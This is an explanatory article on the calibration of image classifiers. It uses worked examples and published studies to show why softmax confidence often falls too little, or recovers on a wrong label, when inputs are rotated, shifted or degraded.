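# Why a neural network can grow more confident when it is wrong about a transformed input

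## What a confidence score is and what calibration means

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a score between 0 and 1. People commonly read the score as the network's confidence in the label, taking 0.99 as near certainty and 0.40 as a guess. Decisions depend on this reading. For example, a hospital may send only the low-scoring scans to a doctor for review, and a self-driving car may rely on its other sensors when the score for the camera image drops.

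A classifier usually makes more mistakes on a photograph that has been rotated, shifted, shrunk or blurred. Its confidence score should fall along with its accuracy, but often it falls too little, and on some inputs it rises even as the predicted label becomes wrong. Explaining why requires first defining what the score is and when it is too high.

### From a picture to a label

The network passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Take a network with three classes, cat, dog and toad, and suppose that for some picture the logits are 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

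score of class k = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, which add up to 11.11. The scores come out at 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for toad. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, so the network returns "cat", and its confidence is 0.67. Confidence in this sense is just the score of the predicted class. (In a capsule network, a design that comes up later, the length of a vector takes the place of the softmax score.)

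The scores depend only on the gaps between logits, so 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three scores as 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doubles the gaps and raises the score for cat from 0.67 to 0.87, without changing the order of the classes. A network can therefore become more confident in training because the gaps between its logits grow, with no change in which pictures it gets right.

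This arithmetic doesn't make 0.67 the probability that the picture shows a cat. The scores are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, but so would any three positive numbers divided by their total. We need data to check whether about 67% of answers with scores near 0.67 are right.

### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the requirement this way: of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every value p between 0 and 1,

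P(label is correct | confidence = p) = p

A model that meets this condition is calibrated. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

The condition has to hold at each level of confidence separately. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten inputs at 0.7 confidence, where seven correct answers fit the condition and four do not. But ten predictions are too few to show much about calibration, because the number of correct answers varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated model gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and four or fewer right about 5% of the time.

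A single wrong prediction with a high score, such as the mislabeled rotated picture people often use to illustrate the problem, is not evidence that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the predictions it scores at 0.95, so a thousand of them should contain about fifty errors. A hundred and fifty errors in the same thousand would be evidence of miscalibration.

A reliability diagram shows where a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. To draw one, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, say ten bins each 0.1 wide, and plot each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far below the diagonal may come from only a few images.

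The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95, and 48 of these are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60, and 22 are correct, an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

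Both bins are overconfident here, so the ECE of 0.11 equals the difference between the overall mean confidence (0.81) and the overall accuracy (0.70). If 26 of the forty in the second bin had been correct instead of 22, that bin would have been underconfident by 0.05. The ECE would still have been 0.11, but the overall difference would have shrunk to 0.07. ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so a change in ECE alone does not show whether confidence went up.

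ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five bins and gets an ECE of 0.104. Sorting the same nine into ten bins gives about 0.18 (with a confidence of exactly 0.70 going into the lower bin). *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two opposing biases. Wide bins make the estimate too low, because gaps in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Sparse bins make it too high, because chance deviations count as gaps, and this second bias is larger for less accurate models. In one family of image networks, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. Two ECE values are comparable only if they come from the same binning and similar numbers of inputs. Even then, the comparison needs some care if the accuracies are far apart, as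 they are for upright and rotated pictures.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A user deciding which answers to double-check needs wrong answers to get lower confidence scores than right ones, which calibration does not guarantee. The usual measure of this is the error-detection AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if every error ranks below every correct answer. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) and others give ties half credit, so the AUROC is 0.5 if every prediction has the same confidence.

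Suppose two models make the same ten predictions, seven of which are correct. Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.70. Model B gives 0.99 to the correct ones and 0.85 to the three errors.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy | ECE (bins of 0.1) | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

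Model A is calibrated, but its confidence score is useless for finding errors. Model B is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.95, yet a user who re-checks every answer scored below 0.90 will catch all three mistakes. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, call the two properties "fully orthogonal". A model can have both. *Beyond ECE* (2026) points out that ECE is zero for an ideal score that is 1 on every correct answer and 0 on every error, as well as for a constant score like that of model A.

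Model A has a close counterpart in a published experiment. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) used a vision transformer (ViT), an image network built from attention layers, that was 85% accurate on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. They replaced the confidence of every prediction with one number, the average accuracy on a separate set of images. The ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, far below the 2.59% they got with temperature scaling, the standard correction, which is explained below. The best ECE in their comparison therefore came from scores that carried no information about any single picture. This problem cannot be detected from accuracy and ECE alone, but it did show up in the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log of the score that the true class received, which more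 than doubled.

Real training methods can also improve calibration while making confidence scores worse at separating correct predictions from errors, though to a lesser degree. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested several methods with a reputation for improving calibration. One of them, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. For a 110-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mixup cut the ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but the AUROC also fell, from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the true class slightly below 1, lowered the AUROC to 81.9%. Both methods lower the scores of correct predictions, so these overlap more with the scores of errors. The team's own method, which looks for parameter settings where small changes hardly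 raise the loss, improved both measures, lowering the ECE to 0.50% and raising the AUROC to 93.8%.

### Temperature scaling and the finding of 2017

The simplest correction for scores that are too high or too low is to divide all logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

corrected confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Engineers leave the network unchanged and choose the temperature T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled data held out from training. A temperature above 1 flattens the scores, and one below 1 sharpens them. For the picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The class with the highest score, here "cat", is the same at every temperature, so accuracy does not change.

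Temperature scaling can slightly change how different inputs rank by confidence, because the corrected confidence depends on all the logits. If one picture has scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, then at T = 0.5 their confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, and their order reverses. In practice the effect is small. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling hardly improved the AUROC even when they picked the temperature on the test data. It corrects the general level of the scores but barely helps distinguish errors from correct predictions.

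Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that the deep networks of 2017 produced poorly calibrated scores, since those of mid-2000s networks had been fairly well calibrated. They introduced temperature scaling as a remedy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. The deep network was more accurate but overconfident. Fitting a single temperature reduced its ECE to 1.26%.

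Their experiments linked the problem to larger networks and weaker penalties on large weights, though they did not claim to have shown the cause. They suggested an explanation based on the training objective, negative log-likelihood. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising the scores of the correct labels, so its confidence keeps growing. In one run, the negative log-likelihood on test images got worse late in training while the test error improved from 29% to 27%.

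This result no longer holds for neural networks in general. Minderer and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models and found that some of the most accurate families, including vision transformers, were well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016.

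Results on medical images are mixed. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such models on four medical collections, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. On brain scans, *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that a ViT and an older convolutional network were both mildly underconfident, with an average fitted temperature of 0.62. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68, but its models were trained with label smoothing, which itself lowers confidence scores.

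Networks with the same design can differ in calibration. The ViT that Hekler and colleagues tested had an ECE of 0.038 on ImageNet, while the one that Chidambaram and Ge used had an ECE of 0.094. The two models share an architecture but differ in their training. Anyone who relies on a model's scores therefore has to measure that model's calibration on the kind of input it will receive. Correcting the scores with a temperature below 1 also raises the scores of wrong answers, as *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports for chest X-rays from a new source.

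### Transformations that keep the label and transformations that change it

An input transformation changes an input before the network classifies it. Rotations, shifts, changes of scale and shears, alone or combined, are affine transformations, which move the content of an image but keep straight lines straight. Blur and noise degrade the image instead.

Every measure above compares the predicted label with the true one, so it matters whether a transformation changes the true label. *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Shorten and Khoshgoftaar, 2019) defines a transformation's safety as its likelihood of preserving the label. Rotation is generally safe for telling cats from dogs but not for recognizing digits, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. If a network labels that image "9" with a confidence of 0.99, a test that still uses "6" as the true label records a confident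 error, even though a person would also read the image as a 9.

Researchers who train digit classifiers often find that transforming an image can make one digit look like another. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) dropped rotations for photographs of house numbers because a rotated 6 can look like a 9, and dropped horizontal shifts because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) limited rotations of handwritten digits to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts to two pixels; a 2 turned by 180 degrees starts to resemble a malformed 5.

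Whether a transformation changes an image's label depends on how strong it is as well as what kind it is. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar note that any image operation can change the label if it is strong enough. Some images fall between keeping their original label and clearly taking another, and the right target for these might be 0.5 for each of two classes. Such labels take a lot of work to produce for every transformed image, and most test sets don't have them.

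Heavy blur, unlike turning a 6 upside down, removes evidence without making the image look like another digit, so the original label is still the right one to score against. If the blur leaves nothing to see and the ten digits are equally common, no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time, so a calibrated confidence would be about 0.1. A score of 0.9 on such images is overconfident. A score of 0.9 on digits rotated by 180 degrees may also be overconfident, but an experimenter can only tell after relabelling the sixes and nines or leaving them out.

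## How confidence changes when inputs are rotated, shifted or degraded

When a transformation makes a classifier less accurate, its average confidence over a test set usually falls too, but by less than accuracy does. In some models, confidence hardly changes even as accuracy drops sharply. When a single image is rotated step by step, confidence can dip near the angle where the predicted label changes, then rise again on the wrong label. Because images change label at different angles, a gradual decline in the average may hide many of these dips and recoveries.

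### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence stays reliable under distribution shift, where the data it meets in use differ from the data it learned from. They trained LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They then rotated the test digits in steps of 15 degrees up to 180, or moved them sideways by 2 to 14 pixels. Pixels that left one side of the image came back on the other, so a shift of 14 pixels splits a centred digit into halves at opposite edges.

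They compared the ordinary network with six alternatives meant to give more reliable confidence scores. Accuracy fell in much the same way for all seven, but they differed a lot in how confidently they made mistakes. At a rotation of 60 degrees, an alternative that averages its predictions over many random draws of the network's weights made high-confidence mistakes much less often than the others, even though it was the least accurate on upright digits. Most of the seven also gave high confidence to pictures of letters, for which no digit is the right answer.

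The team ran a larger test on photographs. They degraded the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures in 16 ways, including blur and several kinds of noise, at five levels of strength each. That gave 80 degraded versions of each test set. The classifiers were ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. The ECEs of the ordinary networks were spread over the degraded versions as follows:

| Test pictures | Network | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
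|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Degraded ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |

On a quarter of the degraded CIFAR-10 versions, confidence and accuracy differed by about 29 percentage points or more on average. Flattening the scores with a temperature fitted on undegraded pictures lowered all three CIFAR-10 figures, which suggests overconfidence. Doubling the number of filters in the network did not improve calibration under medium or strong degradation.

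### A dip where the label changes

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (Soni, Shah and Moore, 2020) goes beyond test-set averages and tracks a single handwritten 1 through a series of rotations, again with LeNet. The confidence started at 99% and dropped to 74% after a slight turn. At 90 degrees it was back at 99%, but the network now predicted 7. The true label was still 1, since few people would read a horizontal bar as a 7.

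Confidence has to dip like this when rotation changes the network's answer from one digit to another. As the picture turns, its pixel values change smoothly, and so do the softmax scores. The answer can therefore change only where the two leading scores are equal. Since all the scores add up to one, two equal scores cannot be above 0.5. Somewhere between 99% for "1" and 99% for "7", the confidence must have been 50% or less, well below the 74% at the angle that Soni and colleagues happened to sample.

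Confidence is therefore guaranteed to be low only near the angle where the label changes. Beyond that angle, the gap between the new label's logit and the others can widen (the next section explains why), and confidence rises again. A user whose picture is rotated well past that angle then gets no warning from the score. An experimenter who tests only a few widely spaced angles may miss the dip and see two confident, contradictory answers.

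*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a doctoral thesis, gives further examples from a standard convolutional network. The network classified a rotated 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence, a rotated 9 as a 5 with 98.8%, and a rotated 1 as a 2 with a score that rounds to 100%. It was less confident when it classified a distorted 2 as a 0, with 62.8%. The thesis uses these digits to illustrate a new method that labelled all of them correctly, so they are not a random sample. The examples are evidence that confident errors on rotated digits occur, but they don't show that rotation raised the confidence, because the thesis gives no scores for the same digits upright.

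Manchingal also measured accuracy by rotation angle over the whole test set. For random rotations between 0 and 60 degrees, the standard network was right 80.8% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 23.9% between 60 and 120 degrees, then rose to 37.5% between 120 and 180 degrees, probably because digits such as 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down.

*Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf, 2018) plots the softmax scores of a ResNet and AlexNet as ImageNet photographs are increasingly rotated, zoomed, shifted or degraded. Rotation strongly reduced the scores for most objects, but scores stayed flat for round objects such as an orange and returned to high values at 180 degrees for objects with an axis of symmetry. A rise after a dip can therefore also mean that the network has recovered the right label. As noise increased, another class eventually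 received the highest score, at a noise level that depended on the kind of object.

Each of these curves is an average over all test images of one class, so it is easy to misread. Suppose that at some angle half the images of a class score 0.9 for label A and 0.1 for label B, and the other half score the reverse. The two average curves then meet at 0.5, which looks like uncertainty, although the network's confidence is 0.9 on every image. A falling curve of this type shows that the network labels the class less consistently, not that it has become less confident about any particular image.

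### Newer models start out underconfident

All these experiments used network designs from before 2017. Many later designs give confidence scores that are too low on familiar pictures, which changes how their calibration responds to a transformation. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) reported an early sign of this underconfidence, using a signed variant of ECE that is negative when a network is underconfident. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, nine of the 13 networks tested had negative values, including several transformers but also EfficientNet, a convolutional design from 2019.

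Hekler and colleagues also tested six networks on 95 degraded versions of ImageNet, made with 19 kinds of degradation at five levels each. For the three models they counted as older (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer), ECE rose steadily as the pictures got worse. For ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, ECE fell, even though these models also lost accuracy.

The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower there than on the original test set, while the older models' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. On ImageNet-A, a much harder collection, the older models again became far worse calibrated, while the newer ones changed little. However, the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because a ResNet got them wrong, so the comparison is biased against that network.

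A model's ECE can fall even when its confidence drops less than its accuracy. Suppose a model is 86% accurate on clear pictures with a mean confidence of 77%, and 70% accurate on blurred ones with a mean confidence of 70%. Accuracy has dropped by 16 points and confidence by only 7, yet the overall gap between them has closed. Hekler and colleagues explain their result in this way. In all six models, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy, but in the newer ones the rise was smaller and partly cancelled the underconfidence they started with. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on severely degraded pictures.

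This also means the advantage can disappear when someone corrects the original error. Temperature scaling on clear pictures raised EVA's ECE under the strongest degradation by 0.034.

The advantage also did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues used four medical collections and degraded the test images in one of them, photographs of skin lesions, in 15 ways. This time expected calibration error (ECE) rose along with the error rate in all four retrained models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The team concluded that the good results on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures, not from the architecture. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error of the four on degraded skin images.

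Artificial blur and noise are only a small part of what can change between training and use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world shifts. For example, the test images came from a different hospital scanner, tissue-staining protocol or geographical region, or were drawings instead of photographs.

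Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. This held on both familiar and shifted images, whichever calibration method they used. It is compatible with the skin-lesion result, because a model can be better calibrated than others and still become less well calibrated under shift. They also found that methods that improved calibration on shifted images often made it worse on familiar ones. None of their eight tasks involves rotating or shifting a given picture, so it is uncertain how far the foundation-model result extends to such transformations.

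### Confidence that hardly moves

Recent large models can still become badly overconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images from four classification datasets. Eight of the networks were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one, a baseline, used random filters. For each task, the team trained only a final softmax layer on top of the unchanged network. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

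The table below gives average results over the 16 networks. Its last column adds the ECE to the accuracy. Mean confidence cannot exceed this sum, because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE. Nearly all the networks were overconfident on the degraded images, so their mean confidence on those images was probably close to this sum.

| Test images | Accuracy | Mean ECE | Upper limit for mean confidence |
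|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, level 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Under the strongest noise, accuracy was 76 points lower than on clean images, while mean confidence was probably only about 10 points lower. From noise level 3 to level 5, accuracy roughly halved, but confidence appears not to have fallen. At the highest cloud level, clouds cover the whole image, which may leave as little to recognize as heavy blur does.

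Individual networks varied widely around the average. At cloud level 3, the ECE ranged from 0.09 for a small Swin transformer to 0.65 for the random filters. It averaged 0.40 for networks that had learned from satellite or aerial images and 0.24 for those that had learned from ordinary photographs, although the two groups had been about equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images. Calibration on clean images barely predicted which network would be best calibrated under cloud.

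To look for a reason, Lehmann and colleagues measured how much the network's internal description of each image changed when they degraded the image, and checked whether confidence was lower when the description changed more. This tendency was weak in networks trained on photographs, with a rank correlation of about −0.17 (−1 would mean that confidence always fell as the change grew). In networks trained on satellite or aerial images, the correlation was about −0.07, so confidence was almost unrelated to the change. The descriptions in these networks also changed less overall, which may be why their confidence stayed high.

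Lehmann and colleagues measured the share of test images that had moved more than the median and that the network got wrong with a confidence above 0.9. It was about 14% for the networks trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for the others. But one satellite network, Panopticon, had a stable internal description and the fewest of these errors of any network tested. The two groups also differ in size, design and training methods, so the team presents the link as a hypothesis. They did not test rotation, translation or changes of scale, so it is unclear whether confidence would be as unresponsive to those.

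### How confidence on errors can rise when no image becomes more confident

Researchers often report confidence on errors, which is a model's mean confidence over the inputs it gets wrong. This average covers different images at each rotation strength, so an increase under stronger rotation does not necessarily mean that the model grows more confident about its mistakes.

Suppose a model makes 10 errors under mild rotation, each with a confidence of 0.6. Under strong rotation it still makes these 10 errors at 0.6, and 30 new errors at 0.8 join them. The mean confidence on errors rises from 0.6 to (10 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.8) / 40 = 0.75. All 30 of the new errors may come from images that the model had previously labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.9, so that their confidence actually fell. Adding 60 images that stay correct at 0.95 completes the example:

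| | Mild rotation | Strong rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 images, correct both times | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30 images, correct and then wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 images, wrong both times | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence, all images | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Mean confidence on errors | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mean confidence on correct answers | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Mean confidence rises among both the errors and the correct answers, even though the network's confidence fell on 30 images and rose on none. Those 30 images went from being classified correctly to being misclassified. The network's confidence on them had been below the average for correct answers, so removing them raises that average. Its confidence on them is still higher than on the earlier errors, so adding them raises the average for errors too.

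This is still a problem for the user, because there are now 30 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.8 where before there were none, and accuracy has fallen by 30 points while overall confidence has fallen by 3 points. The problem arose because confidence fell too little on the images that the network began to misclassify. Confidence did not rise on any image, so a researcher would be mistaken to look for a mechanism that raises it.

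The same effect can hide a real increase in confidence. If confidence on the 10 old errors rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and there are 30 new errors with confidence 0.5, the mean confidence on errors falls from 0.6 to 0.55.

Keeping the set of images fixed avoids both mistakes. In the table, the 40 images that are wrong under strong rotation had a mean confidence of 0.825 under mild rotation and 0.75 under strong rotation, so the comparison now correctly shows a fall. A more direct measure is the share of images that are wrong after the transformation and have higher confidence than before.

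Few of the results in this section follow individual images in this way. Ovadia and colleagues, Hekler and colleagues and Lehmann and colleagues artificially degraded the same test images at every level, but they report calibration as averages over test sets. Bunne and colleagues plot averages over classes. Ovadia and colleagues published their models' predictions along with their code, so others could in principle make the comparison image by image. This is impossible for the natural shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, because the shifted test sets contain different images.

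Soni and colleagues followed one digit through several angles of rotation. The network's confidence started at 99%, dipped, and then rose back to 99% on a wrong answer. The example shows that rotation can restore high confidence on a wrong label, but it doesn't show that rotation can push confidence above the level for the upright picture.

*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) shows two photographs that a network classified with the same confidence, one of them wrongly. The misclassified photograph's scores fluctuated across transformed copies, while the other's stayed fairly stable. Bahat and Shakhnarovich use this difference to detect errors.

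*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tests tree-based models that try several rotations of an input and keep the one with the highest confidence. This search greatly improved accuracy on strongly rotated MNIST digits but reduced it on upright digits. Some upright digits that the model would have labelled correctly must therefore have received a wrong label with higher confidence after an unnecessary rotation. These models are not neural networks and do not use a softmax, so the result does not establish how often this happens in an ordinary image classifier.

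## Why an ordinary classifier can be sure of the wrong label

An ordinary network with no special fault can return to 99% confidence on a wrong label, as happened with the rotated 1. Its confidence reflects how far an input lies from the border between two classes, and a transformation can move the input far past that border.

### Distance from the boundary

The last layer of a classifier works on features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the picture. It holds one list of weights for each class. To get a class's logit, it multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. If we treat the two lists as vectors, the logit is a product of two lengths and a cosine, as Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write it:

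logit of class k = (length of weights k) × (length of features) × cos(angle between them)

In a simple example, two classes have weight vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions, and a picture's feature vector points in the same direction as the weights of the right class. We assume that rotating the picture by an angle θ rotates the feature vector by the same angle without changing its length. If the feature vector's length times each weight vector's length is 2, the logits are 2 cos θ for the right class and −2 cos θ for the wrong one. The gap between them is 4 cos θ, so the score of the right class is 1 / (1 + exp(−4 cos θ)).

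| Rotation θ | Gap, 4 cos θ | Score of the right class | Predicted label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0.98 | right | 0.98 |
| 60° | 2 | 0.88 | right | 0.88 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | tie | 0.50 |
| 120° | −2 | 0.12 | wrong | 0.88 |
| 180° | −4 | 0.02 | wrong | 0.98 |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two logits are equal. Confidence is 0.50 there and rises with distance on both sides. In a real network, the features do not rotate by the same angle as the picture, so the exact angles mean little. But confidence rises in the same way whenever a transformation moves the features across a boundary and then farther from it.

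The last two rows are errors only if the turned picture still shows the original class. This is true of a turned 1 but not of an upside-down 6, although the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

An input's distance from a boundary also doesn't measure how closely it resembles the training data. Pearce and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar input gets an unusually low score only if it lands closer to a boundary than nearly all training images do. An input can therefore lie far from every training image and still score high.

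They tested how much this matters by training a network on one of five image collections and showing it pictures from the other four. The softmax scores ranked a random unfamiliar picture as less certain than a random familiar one 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method that estimated how common each feature vector was among the training images ranked them correctly 93% of the time. The gap is roughly how much worse the ranking gets when a method measures distance from a boundary instead of familiarity.

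Pearce and colleagues attribute the remaining 7 points to feature overlap, where an unfamiliar picture produces nearly the same features as a familiar one. No score computed from the features can then separate the two. A 1 rotated to horizontal would be an example if it produced nearly the same features as a 7, but they tested unrelated pictures, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, rather than rotated ones.

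### What happens when an input is scaled up

People often cite a theorem about confidence far from the training data to explain confident errors. The theorem applies to networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence in some class as close to 1 as you like.

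The proof uses the fact that, as long as the same units stay at zero, every logit of such a network is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the weights and constants are fixed within each. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line never returns to a region it has left, so after finitely many crossings the input stays in a single region.

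From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases, so the logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α − 1, confidence is 0.50 at α = 2, 0.88 at α = 6 and 0.98 at α = 10. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling does not remove the effect, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only makes the gap grow more slowly. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up, proves that adding a suitable extra class removes it.

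Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a 28-by-28-pixel digit can never be more than 28 units (the square root of 784) from an all-black image. Rotating the digit moves brightness from one pixel to another but hardly changes the total, so the digit stays about as far from black as it was.

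Bounded pixel values don't guarantee low confidence, though. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, forcing the values back into range leaves nearly nine in ten of them at their maximum. A camera would rarely produce such an image, and the team had scaled each one specifically to get high confidence, so the result shows that high confidence can occur within the normal pixel range but not how often it does.

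### Drift towards a constant guess

Without such pushing, confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that a network's output often moves towards a constant as its inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is about 0.1 for each digit if all ten are equally common.

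The team rotated handwritten sixes further and further in one demonstration, and added more and more noise to pictures of cars in another. In both, the average scores moved towards the class frequencies. Such averages can hide confident but conflicting answers, but the team also measured how far the scores for each input were from the constant guess, and averaged those distances. Across eight datasets of images and text, this average distance generally shrank as the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data.

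Kang and colleagues traced the drift to shrinking features. The weights in the later layers respond strongly to the kinds of patterns that training images produce. A rotated or noisy image produces patterns that match these weights less well, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. Eventually the biases, which are constants that the layers add, dominate the output. In a trained network, the biases alone give roughly the class frequencies. The team saw the same trends in a larger ImageNet network.

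Shorter features act on the softmax like a higher temperature. Pearce and colleagues sum up the effect in a simplified formula for K classes:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−L × (c + 1/(K − 1))))

L is the length of the feature vector, and c is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class's weights. The formula assumes that the weight vectors spread out evenly and that the features are equally far from all the other classes. For ten classes it gives these values:

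| | Features point straight at a class (c = 1) | Features point partly at a class (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Long features (L = 8) | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Short features (L = 4) | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The value of c does not depend on whether the nearest class is correct. A transformation that weakens all the familiar patterns shortens the feature vector and lowers confidence, but one that turns the patterns of one class into those of another may leave the vector long and pointing directly toward the wrong class. This would explain how a network's confidence can track the drift on average and still return to 99% on a particular rotated 1.

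Confidence can also fall on unfamiliar inputs, as it should, but not nearly far enough. Hein and colleagues' digit network had a mean confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on clothing and 0.46 on blurred noise. A constant guess would give about 0.1. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 on its own test images and still 0.83 on noise. These numbers fit the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, but a user who saw 0.83 would have little reason to suspect that the image was only noise.

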